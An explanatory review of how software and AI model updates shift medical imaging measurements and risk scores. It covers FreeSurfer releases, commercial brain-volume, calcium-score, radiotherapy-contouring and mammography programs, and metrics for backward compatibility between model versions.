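Most of these programs rely on segmentation, which assigns each voxel to a structure. They calculate the volume of a structure, such as the hippocampus, by counting the voxels assigned to it and multiplying by the volume of one voxel. Some programs then adjust for edge voxels that contain two tissues. To measure the thickness of the cortex, FreeSurfer builds two surfaces, one where grey matter meets white matter and one at the brain's outer edge, and measures the distance between them.

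A calcium score summarises the hardened deposits in the heart's arteries on a computed tomography (CT) scan. The traditional method picks out deposits denser than 130 Hounsfield units (HU), according to *Advancements in Artificial Intelligence for Enhanced Diagnosis and Prognosis in Cardiac CT*. Water is 0 on this scale. The software multiplies the area of each deposit by a factor from 1 to 4 that rises with its peak density, and adds the results. For example, a deposit of 20 square millimetres with a peak of 250 HU has a factor of 2 and contributes 40 points. The threshold is fixed, but the software still has to distinguish coronary deposits from bright spots that belong to a heart valve, a rib or a metal stent. If a new version leaves out the deposit in the example, the patient's score falls by 40.

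A segmentation model learns from images on which experts have outlined each structure. The experts follow protocols that differ on details such as where the hippocampus ends. If the maker retrains the model on outlines that run slightly further in, the model will tend to draw the edge further in on every scan. A rewritten preprocessing step can also shift the edge on every scan if it consistently makes the tissue near the edge brighter or darker.

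Measurements of small structures change most, because small structures have more surface relative to their volume. Moving the surface inward by 0.1 mm removes about 0.45% of the volume of a ball-shaped brain, about 3% of a 3.5 ml ball (roughly the size of one hippocampus), and about 13% of a 0.05 ml ball (the size of a small subregion of the hippocampus). The cortex is about 2.5 mm thick, so moving one of its two surfaces by 0.1 mm changes the measured thickness by 4%.

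### FreeSurfer 5.0 and the effect of the computer

In *The Effects of FreeSurfer Version, Workstation Type, and Macintosh Operating System Version*, Gronenschild, Habets and colleagues (2012) made the first systematic comparison of FreeSurfer releases. They processed scans of 30 people with releases 4.3.1, 4.5.0 and 5.0.0, which had appeared within fifteen months of each other. Running the same release twice on the same computer gave identical results, so the differences between releases contain no measurement noise.

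No volume differed significantly between FreeSurfer versions 4.3.1 and 4.5.0, but about half of the 178 volumes differed significantly between 5.0.0 and either earlier version. The average absolute difference was 8.8% for volume and 2.8% for cortical thickness. The average for volume was raised by tiny structures such as the fifth ventricle, a small fluid space that differed by as much as 64%. For nine deep brain structures, the average was 5.5%, compared with the 3.2% that another team had found between repeat scans on one scanner.

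Volumes differed by an average of only 2.6% between versions 4.3.1 and 5.0.0 when increases in some structures were allowed to offset decreases in others. The shift in a given structure also varied between people, with a standard deviation that averaged about 9%. Subtracting each structure's average shift would therefore leave much of the change uncorrected, and about a third of individual readings would still be wrong by more than 9%.

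The release notes for 5.0.0 list changes to skull removal and to the correction of uneven brightness. Gronenschild and colleagues expect that these two preprocessing steps caused most of the shift, but did not test it.

They also tested the same release on different computers and operating systems. Volumes rose or fell by an average of 3 to 4% when they moved from Mac OS X 10.5 to 10.6, and moving from a Mac to a Hewlett-Packard workstation had a similar effect. Macs with the same operating system gave identical results, and the minor update from 10.6.4 to 10.6.5 made no difference. Such effects can arise because mathematical libraries in different operating systems sometimes round the last digits of a calculation differently. FreeSurfer processes each image in many steps, so a tiny difference in an early step can change the labels of some voxels.

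The changes due to the computer had almost no consistent direction. The average signed difference was below 0.3%, and no volume differed significantly after correction for the number of tests. In a large study, these errors would nearly average out. But a clinic that updated its operating system between a patient's two analyses could add an error of several percent to the measured change.

The release number and the computer may not be enough to identify the software. *Reproducibility of neuroimaging analyses across operating systems* compared two separately compiled copies, or builds, of FreeSurfer on the same computer cluster. Among 146 people, cortical thickness in part of the left frontal lobe differed significantly between the builds. Gronenschild and colleagues ask researchers to report the operating system and workstation along with the release. They advise against a major update during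 a study unless the team repeats the whole analysis.

### Reliable releases that disagree with each other

Later FreeSurfer releases were reliable when tested separately. In *Multisite test–retest reliability and compatibility of brain metrics derived from FreeSurfer versions*, Haddad, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2022) tested versions 5.3 (2013), 6.0 (2017) and 7.1 (2020). They processed scans of 76 healthy adults, each scanned twice, on one cluster with one operating system. They assessed reliability by comparing each person's two scans within a release, and agreement by comparing measurements from the first scan between releases. They expressed both as intraclass correlations. The correlation for agreement falls if one release always gives higher measurements than another.

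| Measurement | Repeat scans, release 5.3 | Repeat scans, release 7.1 | 5.3 against 7.1 | 6.0 against 7.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total surface area of the cortex | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Average thickness of the cortex | above 0.90 | above 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Thickness, rostral anterior cingulate | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Volume of the putamen | above 0.86 | above 0.86 | 0.56 | above 0.87 |
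| Volume of the pallidum | above 0.86 | above 0.86 | 0.34 | above 0.87 |
| Surface area of the frontal pole | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.63 |

The pallidum and the putamen are neighbouring structures deep in the brain that help to control movement. The correlation of 0.34 between pallidum volumes measured with releases 5.3 and 7.1 means that real differences between people account for only about a third of the variation in the measurements. Most of the rest comes from the change of release, which therefore affects the measured volume more than real differences between people do.

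Different versions changed different measurements. The measured volumes of the pallidum and putamen shifted with version 6.0, and version 7.1 agrees well with 6.0 on both. The measured thickness of the cingulate, a fold on the inner side of each half of the brain, changed with 7.1. A laboratory that moves from 6.0 to 7.1 can therefore continue its record of pallidum volume with some confidence, but not its record of cingulate thickness.

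Haddad and colleagues repeated the test on 30 people in Hangzhou, each scanned ten times. The results for volume and surface area were largely the same, but thickness measurements disagreed over more of the cortex, and these disagreements mostly involved release 5.3. The list of affected regions therefore depends partly on the scanner and the images.

The newer releases probably measure the pallidum more accurately. When raters inspected the outlines for 106 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, they rejected the left pallidum in 18.9% of cases with release 5.3 and in 0.9% with 6.0 or 7.1. Release 5.3 often drew the left putamen too large and the pallidum too small. Because the newer releases corrected this, the old measurements can't be used as a baseline for new ones.

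Reliability figures do not reveal such a break. *Reliability of structural MRI measurements* tested the same three releases on scans taken three weeks apart. FreeSurfer can process each scan separately or use its longitudinal mode, which uses all of a person's scans together. Average reliability depended more on the mode than on the release, at 0.93 to 0.95 in the longitudinal mode and 0.83 to 0.89 for scans processed separately.

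Some disagreement between releases is ordinary noise rather than a systematic shift. To distinguish the two, Rizzo, Shimony and colleagues (2026), in *Variability in Volumetric Measures Between Different Versions of FreeSurfer*, used two scans from a single session for each of 18 healthy adults. They processed both scans with release 5.3 and the first also with 7.4. For each brain region, they fitted a straight line that predicts one set of readings from the other and examined its intercept (the constant in the line's equation). Noise alone can flatten the line and move the intercept away from zero, so they used the repeat scans as a baseline. Readings from the two releases were about as closely related as those from repeat scans, but the intercepts varied significantly more between releases. Some of the largest differences were in the white matter of the cerebellum and in the parahippocampal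 region, next to the hippocampus.

Rizzo and colleagues warn that the shift could also affect positron emission tomography (PET), which maps a radioactive tracer in the body. Some PET measurements divide the signal from one brain region by the signal from the cerebellum, using outlines of both regions from the MRI scan. A new FreeSurfer release could therefore change a PET result even if the PET scanner and its software stayed the same.

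### Group differences that depend on the release

Researchers who compare patients with healthy people can process all the scans with the same release, so that a shift between releases does not appear as a difference between the groups. Their conclusion may still depend on which release they choose. Filip, Bednarik and colleagues (2022), in *Different FreeSurfer versions might generate different statistical outcomes in case–control comparison studies*, ran the same scans of people with type 1 diabetes and healthy controls through four variants of FreeSurfer. With version 5.3, volumes differed between the groups in both the cortex and the deeper structures. With version 6.0 and a modified form of 5.3, only the deeper structures differed, and by less. With version 7.1, no difference was statistically significant.

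The group averages from the four variants matched closely. Filip and colleagues attribute the conflict mainly to greater variability among the patients' readings. A significance test divides the difference between group averages by its standard error, which grows with this variability. Suppose each group has 50 people and the patients' average volume is 3% smaller. If readings within each group have a standard deviation of 6%, the ratio is 2.5, which is significant at the usual threshold of about 2. With a standard deviation of 8%, the same averages give a ratio of 1.9, which is not significant, so checking only that two releases give the same average would miss the problem.

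The newest release is not necessarily right. The diabetes finding could be an error in version 5.3 that later releases removed, or a real difference that version 7.1 missed. Filip and colleagues suggest checking the outlines carefully and confirming such results with a different program that works on similar principles.

Haddad and colleagues found a similar pattern for ageing. In 106 people from the UK Biobank, aged 46 to 78, cortical thickness was significantly related to age in 43 regions with release 5.3, 32 with 6.0 and 29 with 7.1. They then excluded people whose outlines had visible errors that differed between releases, as well as any region that had failed in all three releases. In the remaining 69 people, the counts were 22, 16 and 13. The counts fell partly because the sample was smaller, but the gap between releases remained, so visible errors are not its only cause.

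The team also tried to correct for mixed releases with a statistical method called ComBat, which they used to harmonise four pooled sets of scans from different sites. When one or two sets were measured with an older release, the relations between age and brain measurements were similar, but not identical, to those found when all four were measured with release 7.1. A few relations lost statistical significance and others gained it, including the one between age and the thickness of the precuneus, a region at the back of the brain.

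A team that wants to check an older finding can run the old release alongside a new one. An earlier study used FreeSurfer 6.0.1 and found a smaller thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, in people with irritable bowel syndrome. In *Brain Morphometry and Cognitive Features in the Prediction of Irritable Bowel Syndrome*, Lundervold, Bjørsvik and colleagues (2025) used both 6.0.1 and 7.4.1 to re-examine this finding in 78 people. Including the original release meant that a change of release could not explain a different result. The measurements differed substantially between the two releases, so a replication with 7.4.1 alone would have been hard to interpret.

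### Neural networks in FreeSurfer 8

FreeSurfer 8.0.0 added deep-learning models to its standard processing, according to release notes quoted in *Confusion about SynthMorph integration in recon-all for FreeSurfer 8.0.0*. One of them, SynthSeg, now outlines the deep brain structures, which earlier releases outlined with a statistical atlas.

McMahon (2025), a doctoral student, reported on the program's mailing list that she had compared releases 7.2.0 and 8.0.0 on the same scans. The average difference ranged from about 1% to nearly 200%, depending on the region, and the two releases gave different results when she compared clinical groups. She asked whether to use the newer release because its segmentation might be better, or the older one because many published studies had used it.

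Douglas Greve, a FreeSurfer developer, replied that the software for the subregions of the hippocampus and amygdala had not changed. But it starts from outlines of the whole structures, which now come from SynthSeg. He added that the subregions are very small and have almost no contrast at their edges, so a slight change in outline can produce a large change in volume.

Greve had also found that the estimated volume inside the skull typically changed by about 5%, because release 8 calculates it with a different algorithm. McMahon's differences looked much larger to him, and the exchange did not settle why, so her figures are a poor guide to what other users should expect. But even a 5% rise in the estimate would lower every volume corrected for head size by nearly 5%.

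In *Recon-all-clinical/SynthSeg Concerns w/ Atrophy* (Iglesias, 2025), a discussion on the same list, Marc Rudolph reports that SynthSeg sometimes seemed to ignore the structure in the image and fill in tissue that was not there. His group, which was deciding whether to adopt release 8, also suspected that SynthSeg overestimated the size of the hippocampus in some cases. These are a user's observations, not a measured error rate. If they are right, the shift in measurements would be largest in people whose brains have shrunk most.

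### A commercial brain-volume program

*Brains are Different on Macs* (Neuroskeptic, 2012) quotes FreeSurfer's licence, which describes the program as research software and advises against clinical use. Hospitals can buy cleared products for the same purpose, but manufacturers update those too. One is AccuBrain, a cloud-based program that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared. *Automated brain volumetric measures with AccuBrain* (2022) compared version 2.0, which has a revised segmentation algorithm, with version 1.2.

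The study tested accuracy on 135 people for whom experts had outlined the hippocampus by hand. The Dice coefficient, which measures overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match), rose from 0.89 with the old version to 0.91 with the new one. In a separate group of 62 people with repeat scans over six weeks, measurements from both versions were highly repeatable. The study concluded that the differences between the versions are small and that both are suitable for use, including for follow-up scans on the same scanner.

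That conclusion is reasonable for a clinic that stays with one version. The study did not measure agreement between the versions, but its results allow an estimate. Version 1.2 overestimated the combined volume of the two hippocampi by an average of 0.48 millilitres, and version 2.0 by 0.07. Both figures come from the same scans and the same expert outlines, so the update lowered the average reading by 0.41 millilitres. If the combined volume is about 7 millilitres, the update would produce a false loss of 6%, or about six years of normal shrinkage in an older person.

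Subtracting 0.41 millilitres from every old reading would remove the average shift, but individual errors would remain. The errors had a standard deviation of 0.65 millilitres with the old version and 0.33 with the new one. The shift must therefore vary between people with a standard deviation of at least the difference, 0.32 millilitres, or nearly 5% of the assumed volume, regardless of how the two sets of errors are related.

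The new outlines also changed a diagnostic score. AccuBrain combines several volumes into an index from 0 to 1 of how closely a brain resembles one with Alzheimer's disease. The maker did not retrain the model that calculates the index, but its input volumes changed. Of 200 patients and 200 healthy people, the index classified 83.5% correctly with the old outlines and 90.5% with the new ones. At least 28 of the 400 people must have received a different label from the same scan. The number could be as high as 104, because the new version may have misclassified people whom the old one classified correctly.

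### An update to a calcium score

Measurements from a coronary calcium program shifted much further in a study from Cleveland. Syed Muhammad Awais Bukhari and colleagues presented the study at the Radiological Society of North America's annual meeting in November 2025, and Carey's *Postdeployment monitoring needed for AI software updates* summarises the results. The team ran versions 1.3 and 1.4 of an FDA-cleared algorithm on the same 110 low-dose chest CT scans. For version 1.4, the maker had added training data, revised the segmentation of calcium and improved the detection of stents, the metal tubes that hold a narrowed artery open.

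Version 1.4 identified eight of the ten known stents, whereas version 1.3 had identified none. But in patients without stents, the average calcium score also fell, from 452.7 to 288.5 (36%). Mistaking a stent for calcium raises the score, but correcting that mistake cannot explain this fall, because these patients had no stents. The update moved 18 patients from the moderate category to the minimal one (scores of 1 to 99), and one from severe to minimal. Doctors use these categories to estimate the risk of a heart attack, so some of these patients might have missed treatment that their earlier score would have prompted.

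This study measured the shift between versions directly, which makes it more useful for follow-up than a comparison of accuracy. If every score fell by the average proportion, a patient's calcium would have to increase by 57% between scans to give the same score after the update. The evidence that the old version was more accurate is weaker, because radiologists preferred it in only 58.2% of cases and a preference is not a reference measurement.

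A second article by Carey, *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery*, reports that the radiologists noticed the change during routine use and raised it with the vendor. They would probably have missed a fall of 5% instead of 36%, although it would still have affected every patient's trend.

Better detection can also raise readings. In September 2025 the FDA cleared an update to Heartflow's software, which measures plaque, the fatty and calcified deposits in the coronary arteries. *FDA Clears Heartflow's Next-Generation Plaque Analysis Software for CCTA* (Hall, 2025) reports a 21% improvement in plaque detection. If the update finds deposits that the old version missed, a patient with stable disease will appear to have more plaque at the next visit.

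### Organ outlines for radiotherapy

Before radiotherapy, staff outline the tumour and nearby organs on a CT scan to plan the dose to each. AI-Rad Companion, a Siemens product, outlines the organs automatically. In *Proposal for a Method for Assessing the Quality* (2025), Tomita, Yamauchi and colleagues tested three successive versions, VA30, VA50 and VA60, on scans of 109 patients at a hospital in Tokyo. They knew of no earlier published quality check of such a product after an update.

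The team first measured agreement between successive versions by comparing their outlines of 28 organs, using strict limits on overlap and on the distance between the outlines. Nine organs fell outside at least one limit. For those nine, the team then measured each version's accuracy against outlines that radiation oncologists had drawn.

| Organ and update | Average overlap with the oncologists' outline | Average greatest distance from it |
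|---|---|---|
| Brain, VA30 to VA50 | 0.94 to 0.95 | 2.94 to 1.37 cm |
| Rectum, VA30 to VA50 | 0.85 to 0.85 | 0.76 to 1.13 cm |
| Bladder, VA50 to VA60 | 0.94 to 0.96 | 0.70 to 0.54 cm |

The brain outline came closer to the oncologists' because VA50 leaves out the brainstem, which VA30 included. A 25-millilitre brainstem is about 2% of a 1,200-millilitre brain, so anyone using these outlines to track brain volume would see a false loss of that size.

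The rectum outlines got worse with VA50, although the average overlap did not show it. In one patient, VA50 marked a separate patch that was clearly outside the rectum, and the greatest distance from the oncologists' outline reached 5.68 cm. The worst case with VA30 had been 1.16 cm. If the average greatest distance covers all 25 patients with pelvic scans, this patient alone accounts for about half of its increase from 0.76 to 1.13 cm. The statistical evidence for a general decline is weak, because the p-value was 0.04 and the team ran 33 such tests, so one or two results of that strength would be likely by chance. The changes in the brain and bladder outlines are much better supported, with p-values for overlap below 0.001.

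Tomita and colleagues say that the vendor's documentation did not disclose the deterioration in the rectum. Their method makes it practical for hospitals to check for such changes themselves. The software draws both sets of outlines in the first comparison, so no oncologist has to draw any, and experts can then concentrate on the organs that have changed. The lenses of the eye fell below the limit for overlap although their outlines had grown by only one 2 mm slice, because a trivial difference sharply lowers the overlap in a very small organ. The team therefore recommends using distances, which do not depend on organ size, to find the outlines that an update has altered.

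## Retrained risk scores and fixed cut-offs

A program that measures the hippocampus reports a volume in millilitres, which an expert can check by outlining the structure by hand. Many medical models instead report a risk score with no physical unit, such as a number from 1 to 10 for how likely a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) is to show cancer. Retraining the model may change the score for the same image from 7 to 5 or 9. Doctors can later find out whether the woman had cancer, but that doesn't tell them which score was right.

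### What retraining changes

A score of this kind gets its meaning from comparison with other cases. For example, Transpara, a program made by ScreenPoint Medical, scores mammograms from 1 to 10. According to *AI-aided detection of malignant lesions in mammography screening*, the maker calibrates the scale so that mammograms fall into ten groups of equal size. A score of 10 therefore places a mammogram in roughly the most suspicious tenth.

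Retraining can change a score through new training data or a new calibration. New training data change the model's weights. If the maker adds many examples of small, faint cancers, images with similar features will tend to move up relative to others, changing the order. A new calibration changes how the model's raw output is converted into the reported score, so an image can move from 9 to 10 while the ranking stays the same.

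Chance also affects the results of retraining. Training a neural network usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order. Two training runs on the same data therefore produce different weights, and the resulting models can give different predictions for the same patient even if they are equally accurate overall.

In *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023) trained models to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using data from the first 48 hours of each stay. For each original model, they produced 150 candidate updates from one larger set of patients. The candidates differed only in how the team resampled or shuffled the training data and in how strongly they regularized the weights, yet some preserved more of the original model's correct rankings than others did. These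 were simple logistic regression models, and chance probably affects neural networks more.

### A small shift near a cut-off

The usual measure of a risk score's accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AUC depends only on how the scores rank patients, so it stays the same if every score rises by the same amount, even though the rise can put more patients above a fixed cut-off.

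Suppose a hospital scores 10,000 patients in whole numbers from 0 to 100 and flags everyone who scores 50 or more. The table shows how many patients it would flag after each of three updates.

| Old score | Patients | Flagged by old version | Flagged if all scores rise by 2 | Flagged if all scores fall by 2 | Flagged if half rise by 2 and half fall by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–47 | 9,160 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
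| 48–49 | 140 | 0 | 140 | 0 | 70 |
| 50–51 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 0 | 60 |
| 52–100 | 580 | 580 | 580 | 580 | 580 |
| Total | 10,000 | 700 | 840 | 580 | 710 |

A rise of 2 points increases the number of flagged patients by 20%, and a fall of 2 points reduces it by 17%. The AUC is identical in both cases. In the last column, 70 patients gain a flag and 60 lose one, although their health has not changed. The total hardly changes, so a hospital that watched only its flag rate would see nothing unusual.

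### Transpara in Norwegian breast screening

In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran Transpara 1.7 and 2.1 on the same 117,709 screening examinations from 47,840 women. The women attended two centres of BreastScreen Norway, the national programme, between 2009 and 2018. Both centres used the same model of Siemens machine. For version 2.1, the maker had changed the AI model's architecture and added training images from more centres and brands of machine.

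Radiologists had found 737 cancers at these screenings. Another 200 were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed within two years of a screening that had not found them. The new version was more accurate, with an AUC of 0.976 for the cancers found at screening, up from the old version's 0.949. When the interval cancers were included, the AUC was 0.928, up from 0.908.

The study treats scores of 1 to 7 as low risk, 8 and 9 as intermediate and 10 as high. About 68% of examinations were low risk with both versions, but the distribution of scores within that band changed considerably. The number of examinations with a score of 1 fell from 14,347 to 10,563, while the number with a score of 2 rose from 5,930 to 10,684. Based on the totals for all ten scores, at least 8,700 examinations, or 7%, received a different score. The true number is probably much higher, because changes in opposite directions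 cancel out in the totals.

Movement into and out of the highest score matters most for patients.

| Examinations | Score 10 with version 1.7 | Score 10 with version 2.1 | Rose to 10 | Fell from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (737) | 642 | 689 | 58 | 11 |
| Interval cancers (200) | 90 | 89 | 23 | 24 |
| False alarms by radiologists (3,071) | 774 | 963 | not reported | not reported |
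| All examinations (117,709) | 11,963 | 12,605 | not reported | not reported |

Although 47 of the 200 interval cancers moved into or out of a score of 10, the total number with that score changed by only one. Larsen and colleagues were surprised that some cancers found at screening scored lower with the newer version. Eleven of these fell from a score of 10, and both radiologists had independently judged the images of 3 of them to be of at least intermediate suspicion.

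The update also gave more women without cancer a score of 10. Version 2.1 gave this score to 642 more examinations than version 1.7, and only 46 of this net increase were cancers. Among women whom radiologists had recalled and found to be healthy, the number with a 10 rose by 24%. Larsen and colleagues say the update's effect on recalls and false alarms in practice is still unknown.

A screening programme may use the score to decide how many people read each examination. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial that used version 1.7, two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10 and one read the rest. Under that rule, the update would send about 5% more examinations to a second radiologist. Of the Norwegian cancers, 81 would gain a second reader and 35 would lose one.

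The study includes a 53-year-old woman whose single mammogram scored 5 with version 1.7 and 10 with version 2.1. She had a 4 mm tumour, so the new score was better, but the increase came entirely from the software. Norwegian women are screened every two years, and version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, so a woman could score 5 with the old version in 2023 and 10 with the new one in 2025. A radiologist might then conclude that something had grown in her breast, even if only the software had changed. An update that lowers a woman's score could also hide a growing tumour.

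Running the 2023 mammogram through version 2.1 would remove the version shift from this comparison, but the radiologist would still not know how large a change to take seriously. Two mammograms of an unchanged breast differ in positioning and compression, and the study did not measure how much such differences affect the score. The scale can magnify small differences. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, version 1.7 also scores each suspicious region from 1 to 100, and any region at 60 or above gives the whole examination a 10. A region's score rising from 59 to 60 can therefore move a woman into the highest group.

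### New images for an unchanged model

A score can also shift when the model stays the same but the machine supplying its images changes. In the Grampian region of Scotland, the breast-screening service upgraded the software on four of its five mammography machines. In an evaluation, one fixed version of Mia, a cancer-detection program from Kheiron Medical Technologies, processed images from before and after the upgrade. With the same cut-off throughout, Mia would have recalled 8% to 13% of women each month before the upgrade and 24% to 39% afterwards.

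The four machines were upgraded at different times, and the program's recall rate for each one jumped when that machine was upgraded, so a change in the women attending is unlikely to explain the jumps. The recall rate of the radiologists who read the same images first did not jump. It ranged from 4% to 7% a month before the upgrade and from 2.5% to 8% after it, so they had no sign from their own readings that the images had changed in a way that affected the program.

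Kheiron then set separate cut-offs, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.27 for images taken before the upgrade and 0.43 for those taken after. With these, Mia would have recalled 13% of women and flagged 277 of 303 cancers, compared with 261 for the first radiologist. Separate cut-offs correct the recall decisions, but the scores from before and after the upgrade are still not comparable. A woman who scored 0.35 both times would have counted as suspicious before the upgrade and normal after it.

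*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography program did well on 115,973 stored mammograms from five services of Britain's National Health Service. When 12 sites ran it on live examinations, the scores were distributed differently from those for the stored mammograms, and the program needed a new cut-off.

Replacing a machine can have an even larger effect than upgrading one. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran another commercial program, ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The program scores each examination from 0 to 100. The median score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE machines and 3 on Philips machines. The sites screened different women, but after adjustment for age, breast density and medical history,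 Philips images still scored about 10 points lower on average than the others.

| Machine | Flagged with a shared cut-off of 23 | Cancers found at screening that the program missed | Best cut-off for this machine | Flagged with that cut-off | Cancers missed with that cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 2 of 62 | 37 | 12.9% | 4 of 62 |
| GE | 22.7% | 2 of 20 | 30 | 17.2% | 2 of 20 |
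| Philips | 5.0% | 12 of 33 | 16 | 8.4% | 8 of 33 |

With the shared cut-off, the program would have missed more than a third of the cancers on Philips machines. Separate cut-offs reduced the number of flagged examinations overall by almost a third and found two more cancers. Performance on Philips images remained poor, and may be worse in practice because Blum and colleagues chose and tested the cut-offs on the same examinations. They conclude that some machines may be unsuitable for the program. If a woman's clinic moves from Philips to Siemens, a rise in her score from 3 to 10 would be no more than the difference between typical healthy examinations on the two makes of machine.

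The same software upgrade can improve some models and harm others. In *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) studied an ultrasound technique that measures how stiff a breast lump is. The machine sends a wave through the tissue and measures its speed, which is higher in stiff tissue. Cancers are often stiff, and the updated software can record higher speeds than the old version.

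The team trained several models on 1,288 lumps measured with the old software, then tested them on 385 other lumps that a physician had measured with both releases. The average speed in the first measurement rose 63% with the new software, from 2.95 to 4.80 metres per second. A simple rule that called any lump above 4 metres per second suspicious would have flagged the average lump with the new software but not with the old.

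| Model | AUC with old software | AUC with updated software |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.902 | 0.941 |
| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | 0.872 | 0.934 |
| MARS, which joins straight-line segments | 0.894 | 0.847 |

Nobody had retrained these models. Logistic regression and XGBoost probably improved because the new software separates stiff lumps from very stiff ones more clearly. The evidence that MARS got worse is weaker, with a p-value of 0.045. Cai and colleagues suggest that the structure of each model explains the difference, but they did not test this. A hospital therefore cannot assume that better images will help the model it already uses. Even where the AUC rises, a patient's risk estimate may jump only because the new software measures her lump as stiffer.

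### How much of the old behaviour survives

An AUC for each version does not tell a doctor how many patients the new version gets wrong after the old one got them right. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, proposed a compatibility score for this purpose:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right.

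Suppose the old version classifies 80 of 100 patients correctly and the new one 85. If the new version also classifies 72 of those 80 correctly, compatibility is 72/80, or 0.90. The update corrects 13 old errors and introduces 8 new ones.

Bansal and colleagues considered people who learn from experience when to trust a model. In their example, a doctor has learned that a program reliably predicts hospital readmissions for elderly patients. An update raises its overall accuracy from 95% to 98% but makes it less reliable for elderly patients, and the doctor wrongly continues to trust its predictions for them.

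In one experiment, online workers played a game in which they judged whether objects were defective. They could accept a program's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves for no reward. The program was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average, and workers had to learn which objects it got wrong. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the program's accuracy to 85% for some workers. They earned more if the update introduced no new errors, but if it did, they earned less than workers whose program had stayed at 80%. The game is far simpler than medical work, but it shows that a more accurate model can make its users perform worse, at least for a time.

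Ordinary retraining does little to protect compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and again on 5,000 for three tasks, including predicting deaths in hospital. The AUC rose in all six combinations of task and model, but compatibility was only 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest value came from a model whose AUC had risen from 0.68 to 0.77. Compatibility can be that low only if the versions are often wrong at their cut-offs. For example, if the old version classified 60% of patients correctly, the new one could have classified at most 64% correctly. Commercial products are first trained on far more than 200 examples, so their updates should be less disruptive.

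The Norwegian figures allow a similar calculation for cancers if a score of 10 counts as correct. Of the 642 cancers found at screening that scored 10 with Transpara 1.7, 631 still did with 2.1, a compatibility of 0.98. Of the 90 interval cancers that scored 10 with 1.7, only 66 still did, a compatibility of 0.73. Radiologists had missed the interval cancers, so a warning from the program could have helped most in these cases.

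Compatibility depends on where each version's cut-off lies, and some hospitals use a risk score to rank patients without any cut-off. Ötles and colleagues therefore defined a rank-based form. It considers all pairs made up of one patient who had the outcome and one who did not, and a pair is correct if the patient with the outcome has the higher score:

rank-based compatibility = pairs that both versions rank correctly ÷ pairs that the old version ranks correctly.

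Their example has 11 patients, who form 30 such pairs. The old version classifies 9 patients correctly and ranks 26 pairs correctly. The new version gets 10 patients and 28 pairs right, but it gets wrong one patient and one pair that the old version got right. Compatibility is therefore 8/9, or 0.89, and rank-based compatibility is 25/26, or 0.96.

The AUCs of the two versions set a lower limit on rank-based compatibility:

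lowest possible value = (old AUC + new AUC − 1) ÷ old AUC.

For Transpara, with interval cancers included, the lower limit is (0.908 + 0.928 − 1) ÷ 0.908, or 0.92, so the update could have reversed at most 8% of the pairs that version 1.7 had ranked correctly. With AUCs of 0.80 before an update and 0.85 after it, the lower limit would be 0.81.

Developers can train a model to be compatible, at some cost. Normal training minimises a loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

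new loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on the cases that the old version got right.

A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily. In their tests, compatibility at first rose with little loss of accuracy, but further gains came with larger losses. Ötles and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a loss function based on rankings. At one middle setting, rank-based compatibility rose from 0.947 to 0.966, while the AUC fell by 0.009. The fall was not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval included a loss of up to 0.030. A hospital might not accept a loss that large for a gain of 0.019 in compatibility.

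Neither score measures comparability over time. Both count only what the old version got right, so they leave out the 81 Norwegian cancers whose score rose to 10. Those changes were improvements, but they would look like sudden deterioration in a woman's record. The rank-based form also excludes rank swaps between two healthy patients, and it stays at 1 if an update adds the same amount to everyone's score.

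Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new version to imitate the old version's probabilities. This worked less well for their purpose because the new version copied the old version's mistakes. Copying them would be an advantage for someone following a trend, however, since constant errors cancel when scores are compared over time.

### Whether doctors need to know why a score changed

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, argues that updates create a distinct problem he calls update opacity, in which even experts cannot explain why the current version and an earlier one give different outputs for the same case. For example, a doctor enters a patient's details and receives one diagnosis. After an update, she enters the same details for a similar patient and receives a different one. The newer version may be wrong in this case, and she cannot check by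 examining how it reached the diagnosis.

Hatherley considers the usual remedies insufficient. Tools that explain a model's output cover only the current version. Release notes report general performance, which is too broad to settle a particular case. Explanations that compare two versions directly would be more useful, but few researchers have worked on them, and they might be plausible without giving the real reasons. He concludes that hospitals should often prefer models simple enough for users to understand. With a points system, for instance, a doctor could see that an update had raised the points for age from 2 to 3 and work out the effect on her patient.

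One objection is that human experts and medical guidelines also change without explanation. Hatherley answers that people can ask an expert for reasons, and that one model can affect far more decisions than one person.

A stronger reply draws on computational reliabilism, the theory that people are justified in accepting the output of a system that has proved reliable, even if they do not understand the system. On this theory, doctors could follow the new version if tests showed it was right more often. Hatherley objects that it is often unclear whether a model is more reliable than a doctor, and that the answer can differ between a whole population and a particular group of patients.

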